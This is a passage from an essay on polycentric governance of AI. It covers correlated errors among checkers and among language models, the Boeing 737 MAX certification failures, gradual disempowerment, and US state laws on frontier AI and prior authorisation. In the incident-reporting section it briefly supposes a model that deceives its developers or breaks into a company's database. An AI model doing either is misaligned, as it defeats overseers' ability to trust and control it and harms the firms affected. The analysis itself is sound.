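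In this formula r is also the correlation between any two centres' mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Researchers can therefore estimate r by giving several checkers the same cases. The formula is a simplification, because real checkers often share a blind spot with some of the others but not all. It also treats q as fixed, but a centre that expects others to catch a fault may look less carefully for it. Four independent centres that each miss 45 per cent of faults protect no better than two that each miss 20 per cent.

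### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after several apparently separate checks missed the same fault. The fault was in ordinary automation rather than AI, but the case is unusually well documented.

Boeing developed the 737 Max under competitive pressure. In 2011 it responded to rival Airbus's new A320neo by putting bigger engines on the existing 737 rather than developing a new design, according to ABC News' *Key events in the troubled history of the Boeing 737 Max*. The engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. According to a fact sheet from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), this went against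 long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

The FAA should have caught this, but it had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing, where employees called authorised representatives checked compliance on the agency's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but didn't tell the FAA. In 2013, a representative had agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing also did not disclose that one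 of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, although federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.

Pilots were the last check, and most of them didn't know that MCAS existed. An alert meant to warn them when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. The FAA, the airlines and the pilots all depended on what Boeing told them, so an omission by Boeing weakened all their checks at once.

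Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its judgements about blame deserve some caution. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's documents, and some from inside the FAA. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too many certification activities to industry. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, which, if true, means the rules allowed an aircraft with the fault to be certified.

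Foreign regulators could have been a further check. But Palazzo and Whitley (2019) explain in *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* that the FAA had defined for decades what counted as airworthy, and the European agency usually went along with it. Dozens of countries had the legal power to reject the aircraft, but they were mostly relying on a single examination, so r was probably close to 1 for a fault like this one.

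This pattern continued after the first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way a day earlier, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the remedy, so the next crew never learned of it. Over the following months, the FAA reviewed its work on MCAS while other aircraft of the same model kept flying, and a draft from February 2019 found that Boeing had broken no rules.

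On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in very similar circumstances. China grounded the 737 Max the next day, while the FAA told other countries that the aircraft could keep flying. By the morning of 13 March, Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU, India and several others had followed China. The FAA still said that nobody had given it data that would justify acting. Canada had also refused to ground the aircraft, but did so later that day because of what its transport minister called new data, as Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max* recounts. The United States then grounded it too.

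These three days are good evidence for having many centres. The authorities that moved first had no better information than the FAA, but they required less proof before acting, and they could close their own airspace without American permission. Rivalry between regulators may also have encouraged caution in this case. An engineer at the RAND Corporation told Palazzo and Whitley that China wanted its agency to have the same standing as the FAA. The bans also affected airlines whose own governments hadn't acted, because market-access controls apply to everyone who wants to operate in a place, wherever they are based. The Canadian airline Sunwing, for example, stopped flying its four MAX aircraft before Canada's ban, citing airspace restrictions at some of its destinations.

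The benefit was probably small, though. If new data would have persuaded the FAA on 13 March anyway, the other centres gained at most two days. They had missed a much better opportunity in the 132 days between the crashes, when independent scrutiny of MCAS might have saved 157 lives. Having many centres helped the emergency response but did little for the original inspection, because only one centre had really carried it out.

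After the crashes, the FAA worked with the foreign regulators and independent panels investigating them. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that this work identified seven safety issues, and that Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at once. The aircraft was still grounded 18 months after the second crash. The European regulator did its own review before letting it return, and in December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over delegated work. These changes made both the aircraft's systems and its inspectors more independent. But they didn't solve every problem at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA grounded that model the same month.

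Aviation also has advantages that most uses of AI lack. A crash is impossible to overlook, flight recorders help establish the cause, and a regulator can ground a whole fleet within hours. If a credit-scoring system makes the same mistake about thousands of self-employed people, there may be no event that prompts a second regulator to investigate.

### When the checkers delegate too

Suppose the plumber complains to the banking supervisor, whose staff use a language model to summarise the bank's file and recommend whether to investigate. If that model makes the same mistake about her irregular income as the bank's model did, the supervisor will probably find nothing wrong, because on this point its review is not independent of the bank's.

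Public bodies already use AI for work of this kind. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, an AI assistant that helps staff review clinical trial protocols and choose inspection targets. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, to which the FAA belongs, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A department employee said it had already used AI to draft an FAA rule that was still unpublished.

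In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the errors, and they had both a strong incentive to read the rulings closely and a way to challenge them. Someone who never learns that an AI system influenced a decision about them lacks that incentive and that chance to challenge it.

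None of this proves that the officials had handed over the decisions themselves, since an expert who completely rewrites a machine's draft is still deciding. But officials are as prone to rubber-stamping as other reviewers, and they also face competitive pressure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists three reasons for a state to adopt AI: fear of falling behind other states, faster and cheaper administration, and more control. Unlike human officials, AI systems that stay under control don't build their own power bases or refuse orders for reasons of conscience. A government may see this as an advantage, but it removes a check on the government's power.

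Regulators may also have little choice about using AI. If banks use it to produce ten times as many documents, a supervisor with the same number of staff must read a smaller share of them or have software read some. Refusing AI would then raise q, because the supervisor would miss more, while adopting it could raise r.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that a supervisor protects its independence only a little by buying its model from a different company than the bank did.

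*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on large sets of multiple-choice questions. On a set that 71 models had answered, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

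The same researchers simulated a job market using real CVs, in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer picked a model at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since good recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable applicants. But the result weakens the idea that somebody like the plumber can escape a faulty score by going elsewhere.

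Newer models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better answer in 400 pairs where the correct choice was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. (The formula above gives about 7.4 times for two checkers with q = 0.08 and r = 0.56.) Across all the leading models they tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as among three Gemini models from Google.

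Five small models with freely available weights were right only 66 per cent of the time, but the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was just 0.07. On these figures, two leading models would both be wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 3.6 per cent for a leading model and a small one. A less accurate model can therefore be more useful as a second checker if its mistakes differ from the first model's, although a small model would also raise far more false alarms because it is wrong on about a third of the pairs.

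This benefit is less reliable when the models vote. A mixed panel of eleven leading and small models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a panel of only the three best models. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were logically related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. To find how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth, Kohli used the formula

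k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent voters. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

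Kohli estimated that panels of people, with ten answers to each question, were worth between 4 and 5.8 votes. So human reviewers also share blind spots, but apparently fewer than the models do. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people was not always clearly wrong. But even where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

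These results also suggest that the simple formula for redundancy overstates how often all the checkers fail together. With the error rate and correlation that Kohli measured, it predicts that all nine models would fail together on about 127 of the 1,000 questions. They did so on 51, while independent models would have done so on fewer than one. Most blind spots seem to affect several models but not all nine, so an additional checker still has some value.

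Models' forecasts may be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable because everyone errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figures also come from different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

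These experiments did not test bank supervision or aircraft certification, and a regulator that gives its model confidential records could get more independent results than one that gives it only the bank's own file. Centres should therefore measure r instead of assuming it is low. Several centres could run their review processes on the same old cases with known faults and compare which faults each missed. They should test the whole process, including the staff, because an examiner who reads the model's recommendation before forming a view may adopt its mistakes, and then adds much less independence than the human panels in Kohli's study.

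### Whether economy, culture and state can correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar worry to society as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because all three have also needed people to function.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Companies therefore need people as customers and workers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can withdraw their cooperation. Ideas spread through people, and an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. If AI takes over most of the work, the fighting and the production of culture, people lose this leverage. This can happen even if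 no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asked.

*Gradual Disempowerment* takes its title from this outcome. The closest existing example it gives is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it would no longer have to worry about them refusing orders.

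One objection is that the three systems would correct one another. States regulate markets, public opinion constrains governments, and people with money can fund an opposition. This objection in effect applies the argument for polycentric governance to a whole society.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between the systems can just as easily do harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape policy and culture. Using one system to repair another can also move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Above all, the same incentives to replace people with AI operate in all three systems at once.

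The economy, culture and the state can all fail as backups for one another if each gets better short-run results by relying less on people. That incentive is the common cause of failure, even if they share no supplier or software fault. Their failures would also be hard to reverse, because the people who wanted to restore human control would already have lost much of the influence needed to do so.

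The argument is a careful account of how the decline could happen, but it doesn't establish how likely or how fast it would be. It is strongest if AI replaces people almost everywhere. People keep some leverage while important work still needs them, and in the paper's own illustration, wages rise for a time before they collapse. The comparison with oil states offers some reassurance, because Norway remained a strong democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already robust. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the police, so its example tells us little about a state that doesn't need its citizens at all.

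The main disagreement is whether voting, courts and property rights can continue to protect people who have lost their economic and military importance. Optimists can point out that many societies protect retired and disabled people who will never do paid work again. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that those societies still consist of voters and workers who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has observed a society without this mutual dependence, so I don't think the evidence can settle the question.

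In either case, competitive pressure affects how much time there is to strengthen these protections. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms and states that insist on human involvement will lose out to those that don't, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. As a start, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, and tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. A government could track its own decisions in the same way.

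### How governance becomes hollow

Polycentric systems can also decline without AI. *Understanding undesirable trajectories of collective action*, from the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, describes how a series of collective decisions can trap a society in lasting "syndromes of ill-governance". Large inequalities of power may become part of institutions, private actors may use public authority for their own ends, and authoritarian or technocratic government may emerge. Powerful actors may also hide their actions behind administrative burdens, which make public programmes even harder to understand.

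In 2020, political scientists Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel included hollowed-out governance in their analysis of these syndromes. The name fits a centre that keeps its legal powers but has lost the staff, knowledge or money to use them well. Before the MAX crashes, the FAA had some of these symptoms. It could refuse to certify an aircraft and could ground one at any time, but it relied on Boeing's employees for much of what it knew. House investigators also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

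Delegation to AI could weaken a governance centre in small steps that each look sensible, even if its powers stay the same and its published statistics improve. Suppose a banking supervisor gives its examiners a model that reads files well. The supervisor then hires fewer juniors, as firms that automate entry-level jobs do, and eventually runs short of experienced examiners. By then it can't easily tell whether the model is still good, so it has to ask the company that sells it, which may also sell the same model to the banks.

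This process raises both numbers in the redundancy formula without changing the organisation chart. Suppose that as four centres become hollow, the chance that each misses a fault rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and the chance that they share a blind spot rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The chance that they all miss the fault then triples, from 6 to 18 per cent. The four hollow centres would protect the public hardly better than one healthy centre, which misses the fault 20 per cent of the time.

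As a remedy, the Ostrom Workshop proposes that "system stewards" use countervailing forces to redirect a society towards a better path. A polycentric system by definition has nobody in overall charge, so it isn't obvious who the stewards would be. In practice, the other centres would have to act as stewards. A legislature can fund a regulator's own experts, an audit office can test whether those experts still find faults without the model, and a court can give people who were harmed access to the records.

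The MAX case suggests that whoever checks a product on a regulator's behalf should report problems directly to the regulator, not through the manufacturer. It also suggests that a centre that accepts another's approval should still examine the most dangerous features itself. In AI, for example, several financial supervisors could each test a widely used credit model on their own data instead of accepting a shared certificate. Separate testing would be slower and would duplicate some work, but it would keep r low. It would make most sense for failures that are severe or hard to notice afterwards.

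Someone also has to notice the decline while the centre can still recover. Baldwin and colleagues propose tracing how context, operations and outcomes in polycentric systems influence one another over time. A supervisor that uses AI could count the serious faults that its staff find and its model misses. If that number falls, a test with planted faults can show whether the model has improved or the staff have got worse. If the supervisor waits until its last experienced examiners have retired, nobody will be left to design the test.

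## Whether jurisdictions learn from one another fast enough

A banking supervisor that finds a good way to keep its examiners skilled protects people elsewhere only if other supervisors hear about it and copy it. Advocates of polycentric governance claim that its two main strengths are mutual checking and this kind of experimentation. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave the idea of experimentation its best-known form in 1932, when he compared the states to laboratories that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

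Experimentation works if jurisdictions try different rules, someone measures the effects, and other jurisdictions copy whatever did well.

- Trying needs real differences between places. It breaks down if every state picks the same rule, or if firms follow one state's rule everywhere.
- Measuring needs a record of what happened, enough events to count, and a law that stays the same long enough to affect behaviour. If a legislature rewrites the law before it takes effect, there is nothing to measure.
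- Copying needs legislators who can see the results and who care about them more than about what is easy to pass.

Political scientists call the spread of rules between jurisdictions policy diffusion. Diffusion can be fast without anyone learning anything, and a formula from evolutionary biology shows why. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the Price equation to competition within and between firms. It can also describe states that copy one another's rules. In its simplest form,

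w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(w, π),

where π is how well a state's rule works, w is how many states use that rule in the next round, and a bar marks an average. Suppose three states have rules that score 2, 4 and 6. If the state with the worst rule adopts the best one, the average rises from 4 to 5.3. If the state with the best rule adopts the worst one, perhaps because it came first and got the most publicity, the average falls to 2.7. If copying has nothing to do with performance, the expected change is zero, however quickly the rules spread.

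### What the frontier AI laws took from one another

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives new biological weapons and attacks on power grids as examples.

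New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same basic structure. The law firms Cooley and Morrison Foerster have compared the details in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, respectively.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
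| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
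| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The later laws built on the earlier ones. Cooley found that New York had taken its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California. Illinois uses that definition too, along with New York's shorter deadline and higher penalties, and adds yearly audits. Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws look like a deliberately coordinated set in which each state adds a layer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, credited New York with harmonising its rules instead of adding to a patchwork.

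However, the legislatures copied these rules before anyone had seen them work. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Lawmakers introduced amendments to align New York's law with it on 6 January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the law in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, according to BillTrack50. New York's 72-hour deadline would not apply to anyone for another seven months, so no one could compare how it worked with how California's 15-day deadline did.

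New York also abandoned a policy experiment. The RAISE Act, as Hochul signed it in December 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly independent audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments removed the prohibition and the audits and cut the penalties by 90%, so nobody will find out whether the prohibition would have delayed a dangerous model or whether the audits would have found anything. Colorado went further and repealed its AI Act.

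The states did learn from one another which rules could pass. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained mandatory audits and limits on deployment. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes these measures as politically rejected. In July 2025 the bill's author, Scott Wiener, put forward proposals centred on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and these became SB 53. Legislators have good reason to care about what can pass, but if that decides which rules spread, the covariance in the Price equation could just as well be zero or negative.

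### What the frontier laws can measure

Supporters of SB 53 would reply that the law is meant to produce the missing evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 tries to avoid this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks, so that later laws can rest on better information. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

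This is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure, but it holds only if the disclosures are complete and true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits should help, but they don't start until 2028.

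Companies may also fail to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two recent cases under Europe's equivalent duty. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. Illinois's definition is also narrow. Developers must report losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured, if the harm is catastrophic, or if the model deceived them in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. They would often not have to report a model that broke into a company's database and cost the company $10 million.

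Even perfect reporting would produce few events to count. Suppose serious incidents happen twice a year without a law and once a year with it. After T years in two otherwise identical places, the expected difference is T incidents, with a standard error of √(2T + T). The difference reaches twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, when

T = 2√(3T), or T = 12 years.

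Researchers also can't compare the states as separate cases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that developers operate nationwide, so the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard in practice. A developer that prepares a report for New York within 72 hours has little reason to withhold it from California for another 12 days. Researchers can compare companies' behaviour before and after each law, but AI changes so much that they will struggle to tell what effect the law had.

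States would therefore learn more from the laws if they counted near misses and studied what companies do, because these events are more common than disasters. For example, regulators could record how often a company's safety staff delayed a release, or how often an auditor found that a promised check had not happened. The second should become possible in Illinois. But none of the three laws generally requires a person to review an AI system's decisions, so states can learn from them about human review only where a company has promised it in its own framework.

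### Laws that require a clinician to refuse care

Health insurance is a much better place to study human review, because insurers make millions of decisions, separately in each state. Many treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve them before it will pay. Software can sort these requests in seconds, so insurers face the same competitive pressure as the banks.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to decide that care is not medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds, even in part. The clinician has to consider the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

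Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had all passed related laws by the end of June 2025. Their wording differs in useful ways:

- Nebraska forbids insurers to use an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal, which a clinician who signs after a quick glance might satisfy.
- Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgement and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
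- Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal even partly, and lets its insurance commissioner inspect them at any time.
- Maryland has insurers tell the regulator whether they used AI in refusing care.

These states also acted too early to learn from California, within six months of SB 1120 taking effect. But here researchers could still learn from the differences between the laws. KFF, a health research organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme denied 6.4 per cent of prior authorisation requests in 2023. If a law reduced that to 5.9 per cent, a comparison of about 18,500 requests with the law and 18,500 without it would show a difference of twice the standard error. A large insurer could supply that many within weeks. Researchers would still need figures from before the law, because states differ in other ways.

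There is little evidence on whether any of these laws has changed denials, and a fall in denials would not by itself show that review had improved. The laws restrict refusals much more than approvals, so an insurer could comply by letting software approve more requests. It could also keep refusing as before and have clinicians sign faster. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, who formally made the decisions, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when rejecting claims in batches. Cigna disputed the account. The five laws don't require insurers to publish how long a clinician's review takes or how often it overturns the software's recommendation.

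Appeals are a partial substitute. In KFF's figures, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of denials, but insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the error rate among all denials is probably lower. If the reversal rate fell after a state introduced a clinician law, while the share of denials appealed stayed the same, that would be better evidence of careful review than a fall in denials.

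Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, began a more deliberate experiment in January 2026. Its WISeR model covers six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) and is planned to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for selected services, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and a licensed clinician must confirm any refusal. Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save it, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests.

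The other states provide a comparison group, and Medicare's innovation centre has a legal duty to evaluate the trials it runs. But traditional Medicare previously required little prior authorisation, so the trial mostly compares AI-assisted review with no advance review and can't show how much the clinician adds to the AI. Medicare could measure this fairly cheaply by giving some clinicians more time per file than others, or by planting requests that the software had wrongly marked for refusal.

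### Policy time against AI progress

The dates of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act can be used to estimate how long a full cycle of learning takes. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* dates the bill's proposal to 7 January 2025, and the law took effect 359 days later. California's first public summary of reported incidents is due in January 2027, after the law has been in force for a year. New York's amendments took effect 360 days after they were introduced, which is a fair guide to how long another state needs to copy a rule.

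METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by testing agents on tasks and recording how long skilled people need for the same work. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it can complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023.

| Stage | Days | Doublings of the time horizon |
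|---|---|---|
| From bill to law in force | 359 | 2.7 |
| From law in force to first public data | 365 | 2.8 |
| From copied bill to law in force | 360 | 2.8 |
| Full cycle | 1,084 | 8.3 |

If the doubling time is D days and the cycle takes T days, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(T/D) = 2^(1,084/130.8) ≈ 310.

If agents could complete one-hour tasks when the first bill appeared, they could complete tasks that take almost eight working weeks by the time a second state's evidence-based copy took effect. Only 179 days, or about 1.4 doublings in task length, passed between the signing of SB 53 and that of New York's amendments. States can copy a law's text almost as fast as AI improves, but waiting for evidence of how the law works takes much longer.

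The estimate is optimistic in assuming that one year of incident reports is enough to learn from and that the second state introduces its bill on the day the data appear. But it may be too pessimistic about drafting time. SB 53 began as a different bill and gained its main transparency duties only in July 2025, so the drafting was quicker than the table suggests.

The length of the tasks is less certain than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work. It also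 calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the eight-week figure is an extrapolation. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress in real work is much slower. He finds that METR's trend overstates the length of the tasks AI handles at 80 per cent reliability by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the factor of 310 is far too high for most workplaces. But even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow about eightfold during one cycle. Legislators would be a single doubling behind only if the horizon took three years to double.

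Faster measurement alone would not solve this, because most of the cycle is taken up by passing laws and waiting for them to take effect. Even if data arrived on the day a law took effect, the cycle would last 719 days, or 5.5 doublings. Regulators who can change rules without a new law could save more time. New York's act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including additional reporting requirements, while California's law grants no similar power. Large developers must also send each state's regulator a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, or about 0.7 doublings. New York's office may share what it receives with other government bodies. A network of regulators could therefore learn within months, although mostly from the companies' own assessments.

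Some lessons also last longer than others. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations goes out of date quickly because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the legal definition has to change with the technology, because one that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models. The best deadline for reporting an incident depends much less on what the latest model can do. For the clinician laws, a finding that doctors with two minutes per file hardly ever disagree with the software would probably hold for years, but a finding that their disagreements improve patients' care would need checking again with each major model.

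### Whether many small trials still beat one large mistake

State experiments can be defended even if states learn slowly from one another. As in Elinor Ostrom's fishery example, separate rules are less likely to fail everywhere at once. A state that finds its rule harmful can drop it without persuading the others. An idea rejected in one state can also survive in another. New York gave up independent audits and Illinois adopted them, whereas a single national legislature might have rejected them for good.

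Critics answer that mistakes spread too. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, describes how California amended its AI Transparency Act in 2025 to make large online platforms label AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect, warning of unintended consequences and threats to users' privacy. By then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, urged Congress to set a national framework instead, and the White House has pressed Congress to override state AI laws.

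The critics are right that the states have mostly copied text, which also means that their laws can all fail for the same reason. New York's original act covered models made by distillation, in which developers train a new model on a frontier model's outputs. The amended version replaced this with California's definition. If a distilled model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations turns out to be dangerous, all three laws could miss it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, but more laws with the same threshold would leave this gap open.

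But the criticism doesn't show that a national rule would be better. Congress would have no more evidence than the states do, and a uniform rule would remove the differences between states that could produce that evidence. The defenders' argument is stronger when the states' trials are separate from one another. Trials in health insurance largely are, since a bad rule in Nebraska mostly affects patients in Nebraska and other states can see the results. State rules for frontier AI largely overlap in their effects, because the same few companies answer to every state and a catastrophe would not stay in the state whose rule failed to prevent it.

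A state that copies a law could at least introduce it in a way that makes it easier to learn from. The next state to adopt a clinician law could apply it to half its insurers at first and to the rest a year later, while requiring all of them to report review times and overturned recommendations from the first day. It would then have a usable comparison within the year. This would cost little, and later states could draw on the results as well as the law's wording.

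## Whether jurisdictions compete by weakening their rules

Governments watch one another to compete as well as to learn. If one state lets banks refuse loans without human review, banks may move jobs and investment there, and a stricter neighbour may relax its own rule to keep them. A race to the bottom is a series of such steps, each a response to the last. Scholars have long disagreed about how often governments behave like this, and some think competition improves their rules.

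### When competition between governments works well

The optimistic case starts with Charles Tiebout, who later wrote the 1961 article on metropolitan government with Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), Tiebout imagined people choosing among towns, each with its own mix of taxes and services. People move to the town that suits them, depending, for example, on whether they would rather pay for good schools or keep the money. A town that taxes heavily and provides little loses residents. The theory assumes that people know what each town offers, can move without worrying about work, and have many towns to choose from, and that no town's policies spill over into another.

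Almost none of this holds for rules requiring human review. Few people would move to have a bank officer, rather than an AI, read their loan application, and most don't know which rules apply to it. Banks know the rules much better and can move some of their operations more easily. Governments therefore compete more for banks than for the people those banks might harm.

Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab modeled competition for business in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988). Each community sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. A stricter limit drives some capital away, which lowers local wages, but the residents who lose wages also get cleaner air. If residents all have the same interests, decide by majority vote and their pollution stays within the community, they set the tax at zero and tighten the limit until slightly cleaner air is no longer worth the lost wages.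 Under these conditions, competition for investment does not make pollution limits too weak.

The result changes if a community has to tax capital to pay for its services. Firms that leave then take tax revenue with them, so the community tolerates more pollution to keep them. Communities can also set the wrong rules if officials care more about the size of their budgets than about residents, or if residents who live on wages disagree with those who don't.

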